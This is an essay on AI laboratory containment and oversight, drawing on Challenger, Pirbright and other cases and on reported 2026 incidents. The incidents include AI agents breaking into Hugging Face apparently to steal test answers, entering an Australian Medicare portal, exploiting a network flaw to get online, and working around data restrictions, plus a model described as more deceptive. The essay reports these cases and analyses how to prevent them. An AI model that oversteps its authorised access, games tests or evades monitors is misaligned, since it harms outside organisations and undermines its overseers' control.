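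These steps were expensive, so the procedures weren't just for show. The decision about Astra is the best evidence that a safety framework can constrain a company, because OpenAI had defined the threshold more than a year earlier and acted even though its tests were inconclusive. The other measures followed an embarrassing accident and might not have happened without it.

The slowdown was also short. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September Astra was on sale and in such demand that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Perhaps the company's engineers had built good safeguards in a month, but outsiders could hardly check, because OpenAI both set the standard and decided whether it had met it.

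A second pause began on 20 September, after an agent in training found a flaw in the system that matches internet names to addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. If this was a top-priority alert, staff missed OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for pausing the work by about two hours. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two more barriers.

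Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. No law required OpenAI to hold back a nearly finished product, so the decision is strong evidence that bad test results can change its leaders' plans. But shelving a product doesn't by itself prevent a research accident, since staff may still run the model inside the company. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

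OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, deals more directly with research. A model now goes through three stages: research in an isolated environment, use by the company's staff, and release. According to 日本時事新聞, the company reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move. Staff use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before allowing it, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round security limits, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model behaves. If the evidence is too weak, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

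This fills a gap that the Future of Life Institute identified in July, when it urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff widely adopted a model rather than afterwards. OpenAI also lets any employee propose that the company disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. But the group only sometimes reviews decisions to move a model to the next stage, so much still depends on the leaders' judgement.

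### How the Future of Life Institute graded the companies

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June from public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven experts on AI and its governance then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

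Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, the top three got B-, C+ and C. The experts complained that several companies' frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. In existential safety, which includes companies' plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, no company scored above a D+.

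The index is an imperfect measure of how safely companies do research. A company that publishes little gets low marks even if its laboratory is well run, and one that writes good documents can score well without following them. One indicator is whether companies endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised. The experts' individual grades are secret, so readers can't see how much they disagreed.

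OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment, though experts gave it only a C+, weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face from a test that had no monitoring by default. The experts had little way of learning about the lack of monitoring from public evidence, but an inspector inside the company might have found it.

### Looser promises under competition

In its first safety framework, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models were about to reach a dangerous level and it didn't have adequate protections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company replaced this approach in February 2026. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

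Anthropic now promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the danger. If all its competitors at that level have strong protections, it will wait until its own are at least as good. If competitors are close behind and careless, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing, although a promise may be most useful in that case.

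In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks in general.

Anthropic's reasoning about competition is sound but incomplete. Suppose two companies would each lose $10 billion to the other by pausing alone, and neither would lose anything if both paused. Both chief executives might prefer a joint pause, but each company is $10 billion better off continuing whatever the other does, so both may continue. A company that promised to pause regardless of its competitors would have to accept that loss, perhaps without making the world any safer.

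The reasoning is much weaker for accidents inside a company's own laboratory. A badly isolated test is just as dangerous when a rival is careless too, and a company can usually fix the isolation and keep competing. OpenAI spent weeks securing its research after July, which slowed it down, but it was still selling one of the world's most advanced models that autumn.

Executives disagree about how strong the pressure is. Sam Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI might seek a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui notes that agreement could be hard to reach. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI (2026)* reports the company's view that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI therefore wants the same thresholds for all companies, but it hasn't decided where to set the first one or how a company would pass it.

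Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also make companies more careful. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies often become interested in the practice. This may well happen, but the evidence comes from a chief executive defending his own strategy. He also accepts that competition can push companies to lower their standards, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

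The stock market's reaction slightly supports his position. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after he announced the six-week delay, so investors evidently didn't regard it as a disaster. But the delay was short, and rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking at the company had spread over the same weekend, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

Amodei's proposals suggest that competition still has a large effect. He wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model can help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The trial may be shorter partly because it is reasonable to start small, but probably also because the company thinks it can't wait longer unless its competitors have to do the same.

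### The removal and return of Sam Altman

If executives give in to such pressure, a board can in theory replace them. OpenAI's board tried to replace Altman on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors removed him, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". At the time, a non-profit controlled the company, and the directors had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors.

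The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman gave almost no details about their decision. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company, offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, signed it after having voted to remove Altman. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

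The directors' reasons for removing Altman remain in dispute. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the decision, so the episode is not a clear example of a board trying to stop dangerous research.

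OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove the chief executive but could not make the decision last. The employees could have left together for a rich competitor, and the company would have been worth very little without them. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Engineers can evidently defeat a board when they act together, but they may do so to protect a leader or their shares as easily as to protect the public.

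Halting one experiment would be a much smaller demand than removing a popular founder. A board might also have more success if it could show employees documented evidence of danger, which a written safety case would help provide. But directors who remember 2023 may hesitate to challenge a chief executive whom the staff support.

### The Challenger launch

A well-known case of managers overruling engineers is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The company Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two rocket boosters in segments, and rubber rings sealed the joints between segments. When the boosters ignited, the pressure opened each joint slightly, and the rings had to spring into the gap at once to keep in the burning gas. Cold rubber is stiffer, so it springs back more slowly.

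Thiokol's engineers had known for years that the seals were unreliable. NASA recovered the boosters after each flight, and some of the rings had burn damage. In January 1985, after the coldest launch yet, engineers found soot that had blown past a ring that should have stopped it. The ring had been about 53°F (12°C) at launch. In July, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The company set up a team to fix the seals, but its members complained that they couldn't get the help they needed.

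On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the launch site in Florida, Thiokol's engineers and managers held a teleconference with NASA. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch below 53°F. Their evidence was incomplete. They couldn't say at what temperature the seals would fail, and soot had also got past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F.

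NASA's managers objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, another NASA manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately.

Thiokol's managers and engineers talked for about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again for a delay. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch, and nobody asked the engineers to vote. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it instead. Challenger took off the next morning and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing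 all seven people on board.

President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers to investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traced the accident to a failed seal in the right-hand booster and called the decision to launch flawed. The officials who gave the final approval did not know that Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. It found that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to satisfy NASA, a major customer.

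People on the call had compared temperatures only for the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. The commission included the undamaged flights as well and found that rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. NASA and Thiokol already had these figures, which would have made the engineers' case much stronger.

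### Engineers, managers or an outside check

The Challenger disaster is an argument for trusting engineers, who understood the danger better than the managers who overruled them. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

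But engineers had also helped to create the problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers and managers had together come to accept damage to the O-rings as normal because flight after flight had returned safely. She called this the normalisation of deviance. It could easily happen in an AI laboratory, where staff may soon see an agent bypassing a minor restriction as a routine nuisance if it does no harm.

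Giving engineers a veto might not have been enough either. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that a veto for several groups would have prevented the launch. Yet Thiokol effectively had one, since Hardy had said he wouldn't go ahead without the company's agreement. Lund, an engineer by profession, could have kept saying no, but he gave way when his boss pressed him. A veto is much more useful if its holder's career doesn't depend on people who want the project to continue.

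Better management would have helped. Lund and Boisjoly both told the commission that the usual burden of proof had been reversed that night, so that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe. A manager who had insisted on proof of safety would probably have postponed the launch. Safety cases put the burden on the people who want to go ahead, where it should be. But even good managers at Thiokol would have depended on NASA's business, and a company can't count on always having managers brave enough to annoy its main customer.

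The commission recommended a safety office that would be independent of the shuttle programme and report directly to the head of NASA, and NASA created one. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, after managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of possible damage to its wing. Investigators found that NASA's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money. The outside auditors that leading AI companies have agreed to hire under a White House accord could also lack independence if the companies choose and pay them.

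An outside check can fail even when it is independent of the company. NASA, a government agency separate from its contractor Thiokol, could have refused to launch Challenger, but its managers pushed for the launch because they had a schedule to keep. A government that badly wants its own companies to win the AI race could do the same. The Challenger case therefore supports an outside check only if the people who make it have no stake in the schedule and can hear directly from the engineers.

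## Secured laboratories

Robert Lund had about half an hour to decide whether to keep opposing his boss, and seven people died after he gave way. One remedy is to give such decisions to someone more independent, and another is to arrange the workplace so that fewer decisions carry that much risk. Biologists who handle deadly germs have taken the second approach for half a century, and AI companies moved in the same direction after the accidents of 2026.

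A secured laboratory limits network access, physical entry, who may work there and what may leave. In a secured AI laboratory, the computers that run an untested model have no connection to the internet. Locks and guards keep most employees away from the machines. The company checks the backgrounds of the people who work on them and gives each person access only to what the job requires. Data leaves through a few points that somebody watches.

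Secured laboratories are meant to keep safety from depending on every engineer judging well every day. Suppose 200 engineers each start one experiment per working day and forget to check the internet connection once in 1,000 times. That makes 50,000 experiments and 50 mistakes a year. If a separate barrier blocks the connection and fails once in 1,000 times, both safeguards fail on the same experiment about once in 20 years. This assumes the failures are unrelated, which is optimistic, since one wrong setting can remove the barrier from every experiment at once.

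People still have to decide which models need such a laboratory and maintain it. Those jobs belong to company leaders, and perhaps to the state, much more than to the engineer who starts the run.

### Accidents and theft

Biologists use "biosafety" to mean containing accidents so that something dangerous inside a laboratory doesn't harm people outside, and "biosecurity" to mean preventing its theft. A locked door helps with both, but many other measures help with only one.

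A thief wants an AI company's model weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without its safeguards. The weights of a large model might fill two terabytes, which a thief could copy in about four and a half hours at a gigabit per second. If the company limits all outgoing traffic to a megabyte per second, copying takes 23 days, which gives its security staff far more time to notice. But the same limit would hardly slow down an AI agent that had got onto the internet by accident, since it can do damage with a few lines of text.

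The two aims can also conflict. A company wants few people to know how its systems work, so that they are harder to steal, but it also wants many people looking for faults in order to catch accidents. It has to warn outsiders quickly when something gets out.

### The biologists' four levels

American health authorities sort laboratories into four biosafety levels. They first published these levels in 1984, and many other countries have adopted them in some form.

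| Level | Typical work | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bacteria that don't make healthy adults ill | Hand-washing, ordinary benches |
| 2 | Salmonella, hepatitis B | Restricted entry, enclosed cabinets for work that could spray droplets |
| 3 | Tuberculosis | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards |
| 4 | Ebola | Sealed suits or sealed cabinets, a shower on the way out, treatment of all waste |

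The biosafety level depends on the procedure as well as the germ. A laboratory can test a patient's blood for HIV at level 2 but usually needs level 3 practices to grow the virus in quantity. Something similar could apply to AI, since a model that answers customers' questions with its safeguards on is less dangerous than the same model practising how to break into computer systems with them off.

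The comparison with biology laboratories is imperfect. Unlike a virus, an AI agent may look for gaps in its containment, trying everything it can reach to finish its task. Biologists also usually know which germ they are handling, while an AI company may not know how dangerous a model is until it has tested it, so the company has to choose the protections before testing.

The scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had that second problem, because nobody knew what bacteria carrying foreign DNA would do. They estimated the risk of each type of experiment and matched it with a level of containment, from minimal to high. They also asked for a biological barrier, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments. On the last evening, lawyers reminded them that anyone injured in an accident could sue, and this seems to have focused their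 attention.

The scientists didn't keep control of the rules for long. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made them a condition of its funding and required each institution to have a biosafety committee. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT, and in 1977 the city passed its own law. After someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress required laboratories that hold certain germs to register with the government, and the FBI began to screen their staff.

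From the late 1970s, the National Institutes of Health loosened many of the original limits, after years of experiments had done no apparent harm. This is a good argument for starting with strict limits on AI, because a laboratory can relax an unnecessary limit but can't recall an escaped virus or a copied model. The argument works only if the people in charge relax the rules when the evidence allows it, because engineers tend to get around rules they consider pointless.

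### The drain at Pirbright

Good rules and a high containment level don't guarantee much if part of the site is in disrepair. On 3 August 2007, British officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle on a farm in Surrey. The disease rarely affects people but spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs, and the authorities had slaughtered more than six million animals to end an epidemic in 2001. Tests showed that the 2007 virus was a strain from 1967 that no longer circulated among animals. Laboratories at Pirbright, a few miles from the farm, were using it.

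Two organisations worked with the strain there. The Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research centre, used small amounts. Merial, a private company, grew it by the thousand litres to make vaccine. Merial treated its waste water with acid, which killed much of the virus but not reliably all of it. Underground pipes then carried the water to a second treatment plant on the site, where caustic soda was supposed to kill the rest. The pipes could therefore contain live virus.

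Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found cracks in the pipes, tree roots growing into them and manholes without proper seals. They concluded that heavy rain in July had probably brought contaminated water up into the soil. Builders were digging on the site at the time, and their lorries probably carried some of the soil out along a road that passed the first farm. The investigators couldn't prove every step, but they thought other routes much less likely.

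People on the site already knew the drains were in poor condition. The institute owned the pipes, Merial sent its waste through them, and the two had disagreed for some time about who was responsible for maintaining a key section. People had raised concerns about the pipes years earlier, but nobody had paid to replace them.

The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs licensed the work and inspected the site, so the government might have settled the matter. But the department was also one of the institute's main customers, and public money paid for much of the institute's upkeep. A strict inspector would have had to demand expensive repairs from a laboratory that his own department relied on, and the government would probably have had to pay for them. A review by Sir Bill Callaghan recommended that the Health and Safety Executive take over the inspections, and it did.

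The disease reached eight farms by the end of September. The outbreak cost the government about £47 million and the livestock industry perhaps £100 million, and nobody faced prosecution. In November a leaking valve at Merial probably let live virus into the drains again, but by then workers had repaired the pipes, and the virus didn't get out.

The escape at Pirbright that summer would have happened even if every scientist had followed every rule, because the weak point was a shared pipe that each organisation could regard as the other's responsibility. AI laboratories have many similar weak points, such as software that several teams use, data centres owned by another company and test environments built by contractors.

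### What escaped in 2026, and who heard about it

The clearest example comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes four cases in which the company's model Claude got into other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened in hacking tests built by one outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and it was connected. The partner supplied the containment for Anthropic's model, an arrangement much like the one at Pirbright.

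Anthropic announced three of these cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 records of tests. The search had missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It informed everyone affected, but those in the January case were told at least six months after the event.

A government laboratory, Britain's AI Security Institute, which examines advanced models, also had an accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a hacking test in which the institute deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on 4 August and no longer allows internet access by default in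 such tests.

*OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) notes that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its models had done it, apparently to steal the answers to a test they were taking. For several days, Hugging Face had to investigate without help from OpenAI, which had the best records of the attack.

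After that, OpenAI searched its old records and found that its agents had also entered Australian government systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

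OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, saw the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived, and the public heard later in September.

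OpenAI caused most of the delay, though the Australian agency could have moved faster. The company took nearly eight weeks to record the breach and another four to tell anyone in Australia. It then named four agencies its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Kwon promised to notify affected organisations immediately in future, even with partial information, and said that OpenAI was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025.

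Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". But a company can report only what it has noticed. Three days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American federal, state and local agencies. For example, it had submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

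Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and considers the impact minimal. That seems a fair description of the damage. But the year's cases show weaker containment than the damage suggests, because OpenAI and Anthropic both learned of some of them only by searching old records, long after they could have stopped anything.

### Cutting the connection

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, blamed its early cases partly on "a failure of operational security". The company tightened its containment and monitoring and drew up practices for outside testers. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

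OpenAI first rebuilt its research network. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company separated the riskier work from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent access rights. It also invested in using models to attack its own barriers continuously in simulation. Then, on 23 October, Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that OpenAI's most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training.

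Removing shared services directly addresses the Pirbright problem, since a component that only one team uses is easier to assign to an owner. Cutting the connection is also easier to check than most safety measures. An inspector can find out whether a cable or network route exists without deciding whether a model is trustworthy.

Customers want agents that can use the web, but an agent trained without internet access, only on copies of websites, may behave differently on real ones. It then first uses the internet when employees start using it for their work. Neither company's ban covers all internal use, although some of the actions Anthropic disclosed in October happened during such use.

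Barriers can fail, so a laboratory also needs a way to stop a model quickly. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) explains that on 20 September an OpenAI training run should have stopped automatically after an alert but didn't, and staff ended it by hand. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output for research. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also stops the models if it breaks down itself.

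The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the model. In the September case, the first alert came about 12 minutes after the agent got through. If staff then used all of the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives them to rule out a false alarm, the model would stop about 43 minutes after the agent got through, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. The stop system removes the mechanical delay, but a quick stop still requires engineers willing to interrupt expensive work when the evidence is incomplete, and leaders who don't punish them if the alarm turns out to be false.

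### RAND's five levels

These measures mostly deal with accidents. The best-known standard for preventing theft comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should usually defeat.

| Level | Attacker it should usually defeat | Attacker's rough budget |
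|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional who tries many targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or a dishonest employee | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's spies, in a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The same spies, when the model is a top priority | $1 billion |

Most of the measures at the lower levels are ones any careful company takes, such as keeping software up to date and checking who logs in. At the higher levels, the company keeps the weights in very few places, gives very few people access to them, and isolates the machines that hold them. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably take years and help from national security agencies.

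Companies had made some progress on security by 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May of that year, it introduced stronger protections, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It designed them to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That is close to level 3 and clearly below level 4. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended levels between 2 and 4, depending on what a model could do, but this doesn't show that the company had reached those levels.

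The accidents of 2026 are only indirect evidence about protection against theft. Still, OpenAI took almost two months to document what its own agent had done in a foreign government's portal, even though the agent wasn't trying very hard to hide. A skilled spy would be harder to detect, so any company that had such trouble following its own models is unlikely to be anywhere near level 5.

### Who pays, certifies and inspects

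Companies should pay for containing accidents, because they create the danger and take the profit. Containment is expensive, as OpenAI found when it secured its research environments after July. A company has less reason to pay for it if it won't be liable for the harm an accident causes, and English courts have sometimes limited laboratories' liability. In 1965 a court held that the foot-and-mouth institute at Pirbright would owe nothing to auctioneers who lost business when cattle markets closed, even if its virus had caused the outbreak. After the 2007 escape, the High Court rejected similar claims from farmers.

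The case for public money is better when the threat is theft by foreign states. Level 5 would cost a company far more than it would gain commercially from stopping the few most capable attackers, and most of the benefit would go to the country. Universities and small firms couldn't afford such a laboratory. A government could build one and rent it out, as governments do with particle accelerators. But it would own the building, depend on the research and have to inspect the site, an even more awkward combination of roles than at Pirbright.

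Inspection should therefore belong to a body that neither buys from the laboratory nor funds it. This is hard to arrange because governments are customers of the leading AI companies and want them to succeed. The inspectors also have to understand the technology. Britain's AI Security Institute probably understands it as well as any state body does, but it had its own accident, so it shouldn't certify its own tests. A reasonable model is the arrangement in biology, where an internal committee reviews each project and outside inspectors check the site.

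A certificate would be most useful if it named an owner for every part of the laboratory, including the parts that contractors supply. An inspector who had asked in 2006 who was responsible for each length of pipe at Pirbright would have quickly found the dispute. If someone had asked the same question about the test environments that Anthropic's partner built, someone might have checked whether they were offline.

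### Secrecy and the engineer who wants to warn

Security measures that protect a laboratory from theft also make whistleblowing harder. If engineers see only their own part of a project, they are less likely to recognise a danger that spans several parts. If they can't take anything out of the building, they can't collect the documents they would need to convince an outsider. If the government classifies the work, an engineer who tells a journalist may be committing a crime, and one who only annoys her managers may lose the security clearance she needs to keep her job.

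In the extreme case, anthrax spores leaked from a secret Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. According to Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet weapons programme who later defected, workers had removed a clogged air filter and the next shift started the machinery without it. The authorities blamed infected meat, and the KGB took away medical records. Doctors did not know that the patients they were treating had breathed in spores, and the government admitted the military's part only in 1992.

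No AI company has that much power to hide an accident. But the companies already decide how much outsiders learn about their security, and they have a legitimate reason to say little, since a full account of a weakness would help attackers. An engineer can't easily tell whether her employer is concealing a fault to protect the public or itself.

The best solution is probably to place inspectors with full clearance inside AI laboratories, with a rule that telling them something never counts as a leak. America's nuclear regulator permanently stations inspectors at power plants, where employees can talk to them without going through a manager. In an AI laboratory, engineers could warn an inspector who is able to see the evidence, and the company could still keep the details from thieves. Engineers would need to trust that the inspector wouldn't give their names to the company, and the inspector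 would need the power to act on their warnings.

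## Government authority over AI research

A government can make an AI company admit an inspector and follow her orders. An inspector who is there only at the company's invitation can do little, because the company can ask her to leave when acting on her findings would cost it money. For this reason, many people, including some who run AI companies, think governments should have the main duty to prevent a catastrophe from AI research. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on their own industry within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

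### Why companies may need a government

People who look to governments usually reason as follows:

1. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company.
2. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.
3. Only a state can make all the companies in its territory slow down or take the same precautions.
4. If an activity endangers outsiders, and the people who run it have strong reasons to carry on, then whoever can bind them all has a duty to limit the danger.

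Governments must therefore limit dangerous AI research.

The harm to outsiders is the easiest part of the argument to accept. AI companies have thousands of employees, but a catastrophe could kill millions of people, most of them outsiders. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who read that warning can decline to buy shares, but a patient whose hospital loses its computers to an escaped AI agent has no choice about the risk.

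Company leaders say much the same about competition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks worse. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei added in his November essay that the public would be at risk if even one company defected from safe practices. Competition is a better reason for a law about the speed of research than for one about containment, because a company can isolate its experiments properly and still compete.

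Scientists and private companies can also restrain research. Biologists put off their experiments in 1974 without a law, and a chip maker or an insurer could refuse to deal with careless laboratories. Unlike a government, however, they cannot punish a company that ignores them and finds another supplier. A government can do so only within its own borders.

Most people already accept that governments have a duty to ensure that aircraft and medicines are safe, and polls suggest that they accept the same duty for AI. It is harder to judge whether governments would do this well enough to be worth relying on.

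### The limits of lawsuits

If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, governments could perhaps leave safety to the courts. Courts handle small accidents fairly well. A company worth $1 trillion can pay for $10 million of damage, or even $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it good reason to be careful.

Legal liability works badly for a catastrophe. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so the most a court can take is the company itself. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $100 trillion of harm, roughly the world's annual output, its owners bear 1% of the loss and other people bear the rest. A $1 trillion valuation is realistic, since Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking funding in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

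Suppose a line of AI research has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, and the company's owners would lose $1 trillion if that happened. A better laboratory would halve the chance at a cost of $20 billion. It would reduce the expected harm by $500 billion, or 25 times its cost, but would reduce the owners' expected loss by only $5 billion. A company that cared only about its owners' money therefore wouldn't build the laboratory, while a government that cared about everyone would require it.

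The real incentive is probably weaker still, because victims would have to prove whose system had harmed them, and after the worst catastrophes there might be no courts to hear them. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that society should rely more on regulation when the people who cause harm can't pay for it or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Both conditions apply to AI research. But he also thought that liability has an advantage when companies know much more about a risk than officials do, as they do here.

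Compulsory insurance could help. American law requires the owners of nuclear reactors to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together, these provide about $16 billion. But Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than ten times that amount. Insurers would also find it harder to set a price for an AI catastrophe, since none has happened.

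In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been enormous, while the company can still pay. Suppose an AI break-in does $10 million of damage, and one break-in of this kind in 1,000 would have caused $100 trillion of harm. The extra damages would be $100 billion, enough to make any board take the risk seriously. But a court would need some basis for the figure of one in 1,000, and nobody has a good one. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages like these should rarely reach ten times the actual damage, which would be $100 million in this case.

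Amodei wants both regulation and liability. In a November passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that obeying AI safety laws shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits and that liability alone won't ensure safety. He would hold companies liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, so a company that took such care and still caused a catastrophe would owe its victims nothing. This is another reason not to leave prevention to the courts.

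### Inspections and promises in older industries

In some dangerous industries, California's workplace safety agency picked workplaces to inspect at random. This let economists measure the effect of inspections, because the inspected firms weren't just the worst ones. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 workplaces inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The study found no sign that they reduced employment or sales, or made firms more likely to close.

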